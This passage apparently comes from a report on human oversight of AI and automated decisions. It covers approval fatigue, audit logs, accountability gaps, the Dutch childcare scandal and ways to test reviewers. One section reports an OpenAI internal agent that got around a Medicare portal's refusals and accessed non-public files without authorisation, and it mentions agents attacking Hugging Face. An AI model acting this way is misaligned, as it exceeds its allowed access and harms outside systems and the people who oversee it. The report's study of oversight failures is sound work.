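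The same research examined almost a million individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model made these classifications, often without seeing the rest of the customer's system. The 0.8 per cent figure can also understate the harm, because it counts actions and not their consequences. If the bank's agent deleted its whole batch of 400,000 records with one command, that would count as a single action.

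### Why approving every step fails

People were involved in 87 per cent of the actions in the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent in complex ones. Anthropic says one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. At the lender imagined by Darapaneni and colleagues, one person had 96 seconds for each of an agent's 300 daily proposals. If the agent took 20 steps for each borrower and needed her approval for every step, she would have 6,000 approvals to give each day and 4.8 seconds for each.

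Even people with enough time to review an agent's commands often stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the coding agent and decided whether to approve its commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

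Anthropic had an interest in showing that people perform badly, because it published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check. That check became the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. The testers worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than someone with real files. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people. Simon Willison, a software developer, questions how much protection the automatic check gives, but he agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe.

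In normal use, people approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests. This alone proves little, because most commands are harmless. But they reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Some of these users have probably changed their minds about what they want. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a proposal they can understand as a whole than with one command from the middle of a task.

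Such approvals may achieve little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a task has 50 steps and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. Without review, the chance of at least one harmful step is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. A reviewer who stops 13.6 per cent of harmful steps lowers that chance to about 35 per cent, and may have to approve as many as 50 steps to do so.

Some harm also cannot be seen in any single step. An agent may look up customers' addresses, save them in a file and later email the file to a supplier. Each step is ordinary office work, but a reviewer who approves the email without remembering what is in the file allows the agent to send customers' addresses to another company. The ICO therefore has good reason to expect organisations to assess an agent's whole workflow.

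In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue that a person who must approve every output is part of the process that produces it. If she approves every output as a matter of routine, nobody is overseeing the process from outside. They expect organisations to rely more on reviewing logs afterwards, because this can handle larger volumes.

Reviewing logs has its own problems, however. The agent has already acted by the time anyone reads them, and the reviewer may also lose interest. For three months, Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors who each checked at least five conversations a week between an AI learning assistant and students on a statistics course. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. The lecturer used the comments to update the assistant only once. Eight tutors on one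 course are weak evidence about banks or welfare agencies, but a bank employee who reads an agent's logs all day could easily lose interest for the same reasons.

### The agent on Australia's Medicare portal

OpenAI discovered one of the most serious incidents involving its agents by reviewing old logs. In June 2026, it had an internal agent research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents later tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

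| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the problem and take the portal offline |
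| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |

The damage seems to have been small. The portal held statistics for researchers, not individual patients' files. OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

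OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that his government heard nothing until 10 September. But the government's own systems had not detected the access in June, a failure he said the investigation would also examine, and his office learned of the email only after nine days. The agency had rated the impact as low, which may be why the news was passed on slowly.

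Albanese said the portal had refused some of the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the refusals. This was a failure of access control at Services Australia and of action control at OpenAI. Whatever limits OpenAI had set on what its agent could do to other people's websites did not stop it. OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company had not intended.

Nobody could have approved these steps one at a time. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. The company began it after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Without that attack, it might have found this incident later or not at all.

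### What a record must contain

OpenAI could trace the access weeks later because it had kept records of what its agents did. Services Australia then searched its own logs to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. A bank needs similar records to find out why its agent deleted the translator's file.

Running the agent on the file again may give a different answer, so the bank has to record what happened when it happened. Darapaneni and colleagues propose an unbroken trail from the source data through each inference, decision and action to its effect, with a separate entry whenever one agent hands work to another. For the deleted file, the record would need to include:

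- the retention rule, the agent's instructions and the version of the model in use, and who had set them
- the documents the agent opened
- its classification and the reason it gave
- the permission under which it acted
- the name of anyone who approved the deletion, when they did so and what they had in front of them
- the command that deleted the file, its result and the last day on which the bank could restore the file

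The list of opened documents may be the most useful entry. If the translator's email is missing from it, the agent never read the complaint, and the bank has to change how the agent searches. If the email is there, the agent read it and misjudged it, so the bank has to look at the instructions or the model. The bank can't rely on the agent's stated reason to tell these cases apart, since it may leave out what mattered. The other entries should therefore come from the software around the agent, which records what it opened and which commands it sent.

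Such a record can also conflict with the deletion policy the agent was enforcing. If it contains a copy of every document the agent read, the bank still has the data it was supposed to delete. If it contains only the file number, the rule and the date, the bank can show that the agent deleted the translator's file on a certain day because it found no open complaint. But once the recovery period is over, nobody can check whether her email was an open complaint.

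## Who is accountable when a person only approved the output?

A complete record can show which official approved a decision, but not who should answer for it. Suppose the translator applies for housing benefit after the bank has refused her loan. In the month the agency assesses, she received €9,000 from her new foreign client and paid most of it out in tax and to a subcontractor. The agency's software counts the whole €9,000 as income and recommends a refusal, and a caseworker approves the recommendation.

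The refusal is wrong, but everyone involved can say that somebody else decided. The developer supplied a tool that only makes recommendations. The agency's managers bought a tested product and had a person approve each output. The caseworker used the software her employer gave her and did not know how it calculated income. All of this may be true, but nobody has to explain the refusal to the translator or correct it.

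### The nearest person takes the blame

The caseworker may end up taking the blame, because her name is on the refusal. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly showed the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, and the operators relied on misleading readings. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about a clogged pipe and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

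In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's automatic braking. Video showed the driver glancing down before the crash, so she may well have made a mistake too. Elish objects that focusing on the operator's mistake hides the decisions of people who had as much control or more.

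Elish studied how the American public assigns blame, not who is legally liable. She does not expect moral crumple zones in every system and thinks they are most likely after a sudden, highly publicised accident. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, but the press learned of them almost two years after the first, and by then inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

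Wrong benefit decisions also tend to come to light slowly, and the claimant may be the first person blamed for the error. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government treated hundreds of thousands of people as debtors before the court criticised ministers and senior officials, not the staff who had passed on the notices.

### Two conditions for human control

It is also possible that nobody is to blame. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions a system must meet to prevent such gaps. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but say their ideas apply equally to decisions based on machine learning.

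The "tracking" condition requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. A system can give the right answer and still fail this condition, so the test is what it would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish photos of wolves from photos of huskies but was really detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

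Housing benefit exists for people who cannot afford their rent, so the relevant fact is how much money the translator had left. The agency could change her file to say she kept the whole €9,000 and run the software again. If it recommends a refusal both times, it is not responding to that fact. The condition covers the people and the software together, so a caseworker could still satisfy it by reading the bank statements and correcting the income, but not by approving the refusal without reading them.

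The "tracing" condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and how it may affect others. The same person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. In the translator's case, this knowledge could be divided between more than one person.

| Person | Knows that the software counts money she has passed on? | Expects to answer for a wrong refusal? |
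|---|---|---|
| Developer's engineer | Yes | No, because he assumes the caseworker checks the income |
| Agency manager | No, because she never asked for the test results | No, because she assumes the caseworker decides |
| Caseworker | No | Yes |

Nobody both understands the system's limits and feels responsible for its decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same problem with weapons, where programmers may know a system's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate what the system can do.

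The manager may still be responsible, because she could have asked how the software treats self-employed people before she bought it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such cases to that of a drunk driver, who is to blame for a crash because of the earlier choice to drink. The caseworker has a duty to check whether the system lets her do her job properly, but its designers have a duty to make that check feasible. If her screen shows only "income: €9,000" and she has 48 seconds for each case, much of the responsibility shifts back to the people who designed the screen and set the workload.

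A system can meet both conditions and still produce unjust decisions. If the managers knew that the software overstated the income of self-employed people and kept it to save money, the refusals would reflect the managers' reasons and be traceable to them. The translator would still be denied her benefit, but she would know whose decision to challenge.

### Does human approval make a bad system acceptable?

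Many governments have responded to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviews 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents and argues that they can make accountability worse. In his view, people cannot reliably do the checking these policies require, yet the promise of a human check makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. It also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to front-line staff.

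Green's example from Austria shows how an agency can promote an algorithm's strengths but play down its role when challenged. The public employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise. When critics raised concerns, it described the same algorithm as only a "second opinion" that a person had to review.

Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software produced a false match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed. A detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but the chief himself had said the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

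Green also finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their own discretion. The score is unnecessary if a judge would have imposed the same sentence without it, and if it does change the sentence, the judge's discretion does not remove the court's doubts about its accuracy. Green concludes that officials should improve a system or stop using it if they do not trust it without frequent overrides.

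The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than Green's first claim suggests, since the social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial used a risk score well. His claim about blame is stronger, because an agency can use its reviewers to deflect blame whether or not they are good at their work. In his cases, officials and suppliers used human review as a defence, but the cases cannot show how many agencies would have rejected a bad system without a person to approve its outputs.

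### The case for a named person

Removing the caseworker would not make the managers any more accountable, and it would leave the translator with a refusal and nobody to talk to. A caseworker can listen to a reason that the system's designers did not foresee, such as a payment that was never the translator's to spend. Even Green accepts that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical questions or a person's particular circumstances.

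These conversations can also improve the system. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on relationships between the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. A caseworker who speaks to several freelancers may notice that the software gets their income wrong in the same way each time, which she could not learn from the screen. To use what she learns, the agency would have to give her a way to reach the developer.

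The other reason to name a person is that, unlike software, she can be questioned by a court or parliament and can lose her job or reputation. Elish also considers this a reasonable basis for holding humans accountable. But putting a name on a form may achieve little. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto ask whether a person's mere presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic.

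Who is accountable depends on what the named person can change. The caseworker can correct the translator's income but cannot change how the software calculates it. The manager can have the software changed or withdrawn but never meets the translator. The agency would therefore do better to name the caseworker as accountable for the individual decision and the manager for the system, and to require the caseworker to report recurring errors to the manager. The agency would remain legally liable, as it usually is when its staff make a mistake. The EDPS warns that adding a human should not deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

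### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office administers an allowance that helps parents pay for childcare. From the mid-2000s until 2019, it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Some parents lost their homes, and social workers took more than 1,600 children from affected families.

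*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, traces how this happened, starting with the law. In 2004 the government's advisers recommended a hardship clause that would have let the tax office depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet rejected it, in effect because it wanted the office to apply the rules mechanically, and parliament passed the law without the clause.

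The tax office then chose an "all or nothing" approach. If a parent received €10,000 in a year but failed to pay €300 of her own share of the childcare costs, the office could reclaim the full €10,000. A missing signature could have the same result. The law did not require this. In 2009 the state's lawyer had advised the office that it could reduce the allowance and should assess each case individually, and had called the stricter option only "arguable". The Council of State, the highest administrative court, did not object to the office's choice. Officials later treated the court's rulings as proof that they had no choice.

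Officials refused a personal repayment plan to any parent they suspected of malice or gross negligence. A parent who owed €10,000 then had to repay it in 24 instalments of about €417. According to official memoranda from 2019, officials rejected about two-thirds of requests for this reason, often without a second official looking at the case.

From 2013 the Dutch tax office increased its checks on new applications. A self-learning model, trained on correct and incorrect applications, used several dozen indicators to select suspicious applications for officials to check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority found that the model had discriminated at least between March 2016 and October 2018, because one indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority also found that in May 2018 the office still held data on the dual nationality of more than 1.4 million people.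 It should have removed those data in 2014, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

At least part of the blame for the scandal lies with people, who made the all-or-nothing rule. A special anti-fraud team also investigated childcare providers, and the tax office then stopped the allowances of whole groups of the providers' customers before anyone had examined the individual parents. Officials assumed that 80 per cent of such parents were in the wrong, but the committee found no evidence for that figure. Risk profiles were outside the committee's remit, so its report cannot show how many families came under suspicion because of the model.

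Everyone involved could blame someone else. Officials who checked an application could say that the model had selected it, and the tax office could cite the courts. The ministers in charge had supported strict action against fraud but testified that they had not known important details of how the office carried it out. The committee blamed the legislators, the administration and the courts, and said no leading politician or official had taken responsibility for the affair.

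However, some people did understand what was happening, so this was not a responsibility gap in the philosophical sense. Senior tax officials knew that their group checks could hit innocent parents. In 2015 they noted that they should raise this "dilemma" with politicians, but the item later disappeared from their list. In March 2017 a specialist in the benefits department wrote a memo to its managers about the office's errors and argued for compensation. The specialist could not solve the problem alone, and nobody told the responsible minister, who could have acted, about the memo.

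The penalties did little for the parents. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, which DutchNews.nl (2021) described as a gesture to show responsibility. The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million, but a lawyer at Pinsent Masons pointed out that the fine was taxpayers' money and would return to the budget that funds the office. In February 2024 many parents were still waiting for effective compensation, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

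### The affected person as a check

The translator can check the refusal in a way the agency's own reviewers cannot, because she knows where the €9,000 went, and she has a strong reason to look for the mistake. The Dutch inquiry shows how much such a person can add to internal reports, though a complaint exposes a faulty system only if someone looks for others like it. In 2015 and 2016 the junior finance minister received statistics on the anti-fraud team's results, which did not cover its methods or the effects on families. Another minister had already received letters in 2013 and 2014 in which parents and their supporters described the huge repayments. He said it was not clear to him how many parents were affected, so the letters did not lead to a change.

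To contest a decision, a person must know about it and understand the reasons, so European law gives people rights to notice and explanation. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that the Dutch parents lost their allowance without learning why.

A missing explanation can prevent an appeal. Suppose the benefit is worth €2,400 to the translator over a year, and appealing would cost her €500 in lost work. If the agency gives no reason for its decision, she may put her chance of winning at 20 per cent. The appeal then has an expected value of €480, which is less than it would cost, so she gives up. If the agency tells her that it counted €9,000 as income, she can see the mistake and may put her chance at 80 per cent, which raises the expected value to €1,920.

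Other obstacles make appeals harder or less likely to succeed. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) reports that digitisation and budget cuts reduced access to help for Dutch people who struggled with forms. The tax office was slow to handle objections, and its reviews were not independent of the official who had made the first assessment. Elish adds that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights, a particular danger when an agency has just accused them of fraud. Even where appeals usually succeed, most people do not appeal, as with the American Medicare patients whose insurers refused them prior approval. An agency therefore cannot treat a low number of appeals as evidence that its decisions are right.

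Appeals also miss some errors. People who receive too much money rarely complain. A parent without Dutch citizenship could not have learned from her own case that the model took nationality into account. The data protection authority could find this because it examined the whole system.

An appeal can also fail because the rule itself is the problem. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, notes that remedies for algorithmic decisions usually take as given the outcome people are supposed to aim for. They help a person get a better result under the existing criteria but don't help them question those criteria. Dutch parents went to court, but for years the judges accepted the all-or-nothing approach, and each ruling gave the tax office another reason to continue. The Council of State changed its position only in October 2019.

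## What makes oversight work, and when is case-by-case review the wrong safeguard?

Appeals and inquiries correct wrong decisions after they have done harm, so organisations still want a reviewer who stops a wrong refusal before it takes effect. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person can do this only if they can change something ("causal power"), know enough about the situation ("epistemic access"), control their own actions ("self-control") and want to do the job properly ("fitting intentions").

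The EDPS adopted this list in 2025 but replaced self-control with "agency", meaning that the operator can override the system when she should. The two versions highlight different failures, and a bank has reason to check for both. A loan officer lacks self-control in Sterz's sense if she is exhausted, or if the work is so dull that no normal person could stay focused. She lacks agency in the EDPS's sense if she fears what her employer will do if she overrides the score.

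### Testing the four conditions

| Condition | How it can fail | A test the bank could run |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | The officer overrides a refusal, but another program restores it overnight | Override a refusal in a test file and see whether the system releases the loan |
| Access to relevant information | The hospital letter sits in a system she cannot open | Give officers files whose error shows only in an attached letter, and count how many find it |
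| Agency, including self-control | She is tired, or her manager questions every override | Compare the errors she catches early and late in a shift, and check whether officers who override often get worse appraisals |
| Fitting intentions | Her bonus depends on the number of files she closes | Read the bonus rules, and compare how often she corrects errors against different groups of applicants |

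Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator who suspects a fault halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The bank could test this authority with a drill.

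Intentions are the hardest of the four to observe, and they can be wrong without any ill will. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must invite only the best candidates and prevent unfairness. Her two duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair shortlist is to invite someone who looks weaker on paper. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

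*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), similarly recommends examining a person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. Diligence may be easier to check than intention, because a log can show whether an officer opened the letter.

The four conditions are better at explaining why a review failed than at predicting whether one will succeed. Sterz and colleagues call a reviewer's knowledge sufficient if she knows enough to achieve her objectives, so whenever she misses an error, someone can say she did not know enough. The bank has to measure results to find out how well review works. Gaube and colleagues, for example, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

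### Deciding before seeing the output

An officer who sees "refuse" first may mainly notice the facts that support a refusal. The bank could prevent this by hiding the output until she has recorded her own judgement.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this idea online with 199 people. They looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

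| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, holding its suggestion back made people less likely to follow it, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The overall result barely changed, apparently because participants also rejected some good suggestions. By a rough calculation from these averages, success when the AI was right fell from about 72 to about 67 per cent. The three ways of holding the suggestion back did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to think that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

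Participants who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A bank that chooses the screen its officers prefer may therefore choose badly.

Evidence on prompts that make people reflect is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment, with a sample of 373, on assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three interventions designed to interrupt automatic acceptance failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations caused, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding thought. The psychiatric result should count for more, because judging whether a patient is dangerous is much closer to a consequential decision than choosing an ingredient is.

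A prompt also gives the reviewer no new facts. *AI Watchdog* mentions five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. The bank may therefore achieve more by showing the officer the hospital letter beside the missed payments than by asking whether she is sure.

Recording a first judgement takes as long as deciding the case, so an officer with 48 seconds per file cannot do it. She could also type "refuse" every time just to unlock the score. The record is still valuable because it shows the bank what she would have decided without the score.

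### Protected time and unaided practice

The EDPS's checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during review, and rest periods after demanding decisions. Too little time limits how many errors any reviewer can catch, so a workload cap is probably necessary, though the checklist cites no trial of one.

Reviewers can lose interest even when they have enough time. Faas and colleagues tried to make tutors' repetitive review work more engaging by adding two features to the screen. A filter that let the tutors choose which conversations to focus on made the task more stimulating, and a way to share cases gave them a sense of community. The tutors still doubted that their comments mattered. A bank could address a similar doubt in its loan officer by telling her what happened after her overrides, including whether the borrowers she approved repaid.

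The checklist also recommends testing operators periodically without the system. Regular practice might slow the loss of skill, though nobody has shown this for caseworkers. The clearer benefit is that the bank learns how often the officer is wrong when she works alone. The bank should use old files with known outcomes, since a current applicant might get a worse decision from the officer than from the software.

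### Planting known errors

Airports test security screeners by adding fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. The software immediately tells the screener whether she found or missed the item. The EDPS recommends the technique for keeping reviewers alert but gives no figures on how much it helps.

A bank could test its officers by slipping files with known errors into their work. If they catch 62 of 100, the best estimate of their catch rate is 62 per cent, but another 100 files would probably give a different number. The 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from about 52 to 71 per cent, so the officers probably catch more than half of such errors and miss more than a quarter.

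Judging one officer is harder. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the interval for her detection rate runs from about 39 to 78 per cent, which is too wide to show whether she is better or worse than her colleagues. At one planted file a day, she would need about 100 working days to reach the larger sample.

The bank must read the catch rate together with the number of correct outputs the officer overrides, since an officer who rejects everything catches every planted error. The rate also covers only the kinds of error the bank thought to plant. If nobody at the bank knows that the model misreads photographed letters, no test file will contain that mistake.

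Planting errors also changes the officer's job. Suppose the system is wrong in one file out of 100 and the bank plants errors in two more. The officer now sees three times as many errors, so she has more reason to look for them. Applicants benefit, but her catch rate might fall if the bank stopped the tests. The EDPS's checklist therefore recommends planting errors regularly, provided the tests neither harm anyone nor make the operators' work worse.

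For high-impact decisions, the checklist recommends two independent reviewers. If each catches 62 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss only about 14 per cent (0.38 × 0.38). The share is higher if they tend to miss the same errors. For example, two officers will make the same mistake if the hospital letter is missing from both their screens. Shared errors like this may be one reason a second person made no significant difference in Skitka's experiments.

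### Why an override rate proves little

An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, according to the EDPS. The rate could be that high because the system is excellent or because officers are inattentive. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) makes the same point about processes with almost no overrides.

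If officers record a first judgement, the bank can separate people who agree with the system from people who give in to it. Suppose two loan officers each override 5 per cent of 1,000 outputs:

| First judgement and final decision | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system from the start | 945 | 500 |
| Disagreed, then followed the system | 5 | 450 |
| Disagreed and overrode the system | 50 | 50 |

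*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, a measure of how often people change their first answer to adopt the AI's. Officers A and B have identical override rates, but A switched in 5 of 55 disagreements (9 per cent) and B in 450 of 500 (90 per cent).

Officer B may still be the better reviewer if the system was right in most of those 450 cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also accounts for whether the person or the AI was right. A person who was right at first can keep that answer or switch to the AI's wrong one, and a person who was wrong can accept or reject the AI's correction. When the person's first answer matches the advice, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) likewise counts overrides that correct errors separately from those that cause them.

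A good reviewer can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference, according to the definition used in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). The bank can measure this only in cases where it knows the right answer, such as those where it has planted errors. The override rate can still signal a problem. If it halves in the week after the bank doubles its officers' workload, a manager should find out why.

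### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

The bank could save its officers' time for the cases in which they are most likely to help. Let p be the system's estimate of the chance that its own output is wrong, h the reviewer's error rate on such cases, L the cost of a wrong decision and k the cost of a review. Accepting the output has an expected cost of pL, while sending the case to a person costs hL + k. Review is cheaper when pL > hL + k, or:

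p > h + k/L

Suppose a wrong decision costs the bank and the applicant €400 in total, and a review costs €12 of an officer's time. A review then costs 3 per cent as much as a wrong decision. If officers get 6 per cent of such cases wrong, the bank should send them every case in which the system's chance of error exceeds 9 per cent, the sum of the two figures.

The result depends on setting h to the officer's error rate on doubtful cases, not on all files. Cases that are hard for the software are often hard for people too, so an officer who is wrong in 6 per cent of all files might be wrong in 15 per cent of the doubtful ones. The threshold then rises to 18 per cent, and a case the software has a 12 per cent chance of getting wrong stays with the software, because a person would probably do no better.

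Sterz and colleagues describe a version of selective review in which the system proposes a set of possible answers instead of one. A statistical method guarantees that the set contains the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set has only one answer, the system decides alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, restricting people to the proposed answers made the final decisions more accurate.

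Selective review depends on how well the system estimates its own uncertainty, so that estimate needs testing. For their medical agents, Chatrath and colleagues chose the policy that met the target with the least human review on one set of cases, then tested it unchanged on cases they hadn't used to choose it. Without the second step, a bank could pick a threshold that happened to work on last year's files but would fail on next year's.

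Even a tested threshold misses errors that the system makes with high confidence, because those cases never reach a person. Suppose the system sends 1,000 of 10,000 applications to officers and decides the other 9,000 alone, with an average estimated error of 1 per cent. The bank then expects 90 wrong decisions. But the model ignores letters sent as photographs without lowering its confidence estimates, so the true error rate is 3 per cent, or 270 wrong decisions. The translator photographed her hospital letter, so the officers might never see her application, even if they handle their own 1,000 cases perfectly.

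### Auditing at random

To find errors among the system's high-confidence decisions, the bank has to review a sample of those decisions. It should choose the sample at random, because any other method may miss the same errors that the system missed.

Suppose an auditor examines 300 of these decisions and finds no error. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of a clean sample would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The bank can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. At eight minutes a file, the audit takes 40 hours, or one person's working week.

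The conclusion holds only if the auditor recognises errors when she sees them. If she notices only half of them, a clean sample shows that the rate of noticeable errors is below 1 per cent, so the true rate could be nearly 2 per cent. She should therefore read the whole file, including the photographed letter, and reach her own decision before she sees the system's.

A clean sample is also weak evidence about small groups. If 5 per cent of applicants are self-employed, about 15 of the 300 files will be theirs. Finding no errors in 15 files is compatible with an error rate of up to 18 per cent in that group. The bank would have to audit 300 files from self-employed applicants to be as sure about them as about everyone else.

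The strength of the evidence from a sample depends mainly on the number of files reviewed, not their share of the total. The EDPS's checklist gives 10 per cent as an example of a sampling rate. Ten per cent of 500 decisions is 50 files, which can rule out only error rates above about 6 per cent. Ten per cent of 2 million is 200,000 files, far more than needed to estimate the overall error rate.

Auditors also have to report errors in the sample to someone who can change the system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns and redesign or retrain the system. An auditor who finds three errors, all involving photographed letters, should report the pattern so that the bank can search for similar errors.

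### When should nobody review each case?

Green doubts that better design can make case-by-case review work. He argues that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and that judging a prediction is harder than making one. Better training and screens could help, but he thinks the deeper problem is that even perfect reviewers would make it harder to object to a system that should not exist.

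His first argument is strong when the reviewer has only the information the system used, but weaker when she has evidence of her own, as the child welfare workers in Allegheny County did.

Review can also come too late. The EDPS gives the example of a system that selects people for arrest. An officer may later release someone the system wrongly selected, but by then the police have already detained an innocent person.

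An organisation has three main alternatives to reviewing every case. They suit different decisions:

| Safeguard | Stakes | Can the organisation undo a mistake? | Volume | Can someone recognise an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every case | High | Often not fully | Low enough to read each file | Yes, from evidence the system lacks |
| Full automation with audit and appeal | Low or moderate | Yes, and quickly | High | Yes, at least afterwards |
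| Institutional oversight before use | High | Only with difficulty | Usually high | Uncertain until someone tests it |
| No automation | Very high | No | Usually low | Not reliably |

The middle two can go together, since an institution might examine a system and conclude that it should run without reviewers.

### Full automation with audit and appeal

A railway company can refund tickets for late trains automatically by comparing arrival times with the timetable. The rule requires no discretion, a mistake costs a few euros, and the passenger knows whether her train was late. Green recommends relying mainly or solely on an algorithm when a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. In his view, too much human involvement could make such decisions worse.

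Some decisions can be divided between software and people. A benefits agency could let software approve clear applications and send every possible refusal to a caseworker. Claimants with simple cases would get their money sooner, and nobody would be refused a benefit without a person reading the file. The agency would have to accept some wrongful payments and use audits to limit them.

The strongest objection to an audit is that it measures the error rate without helping most of the people affected by the errors. If 90 of the bank's 9,000 automated decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them. The other 87 applicants depend on an appeal, which many people never make. That may be acceptable when a mistake costs a passenger €8, but it is much harder to defend when the translator loses her flat before anyone answers her complaint.

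### Institutional oversight
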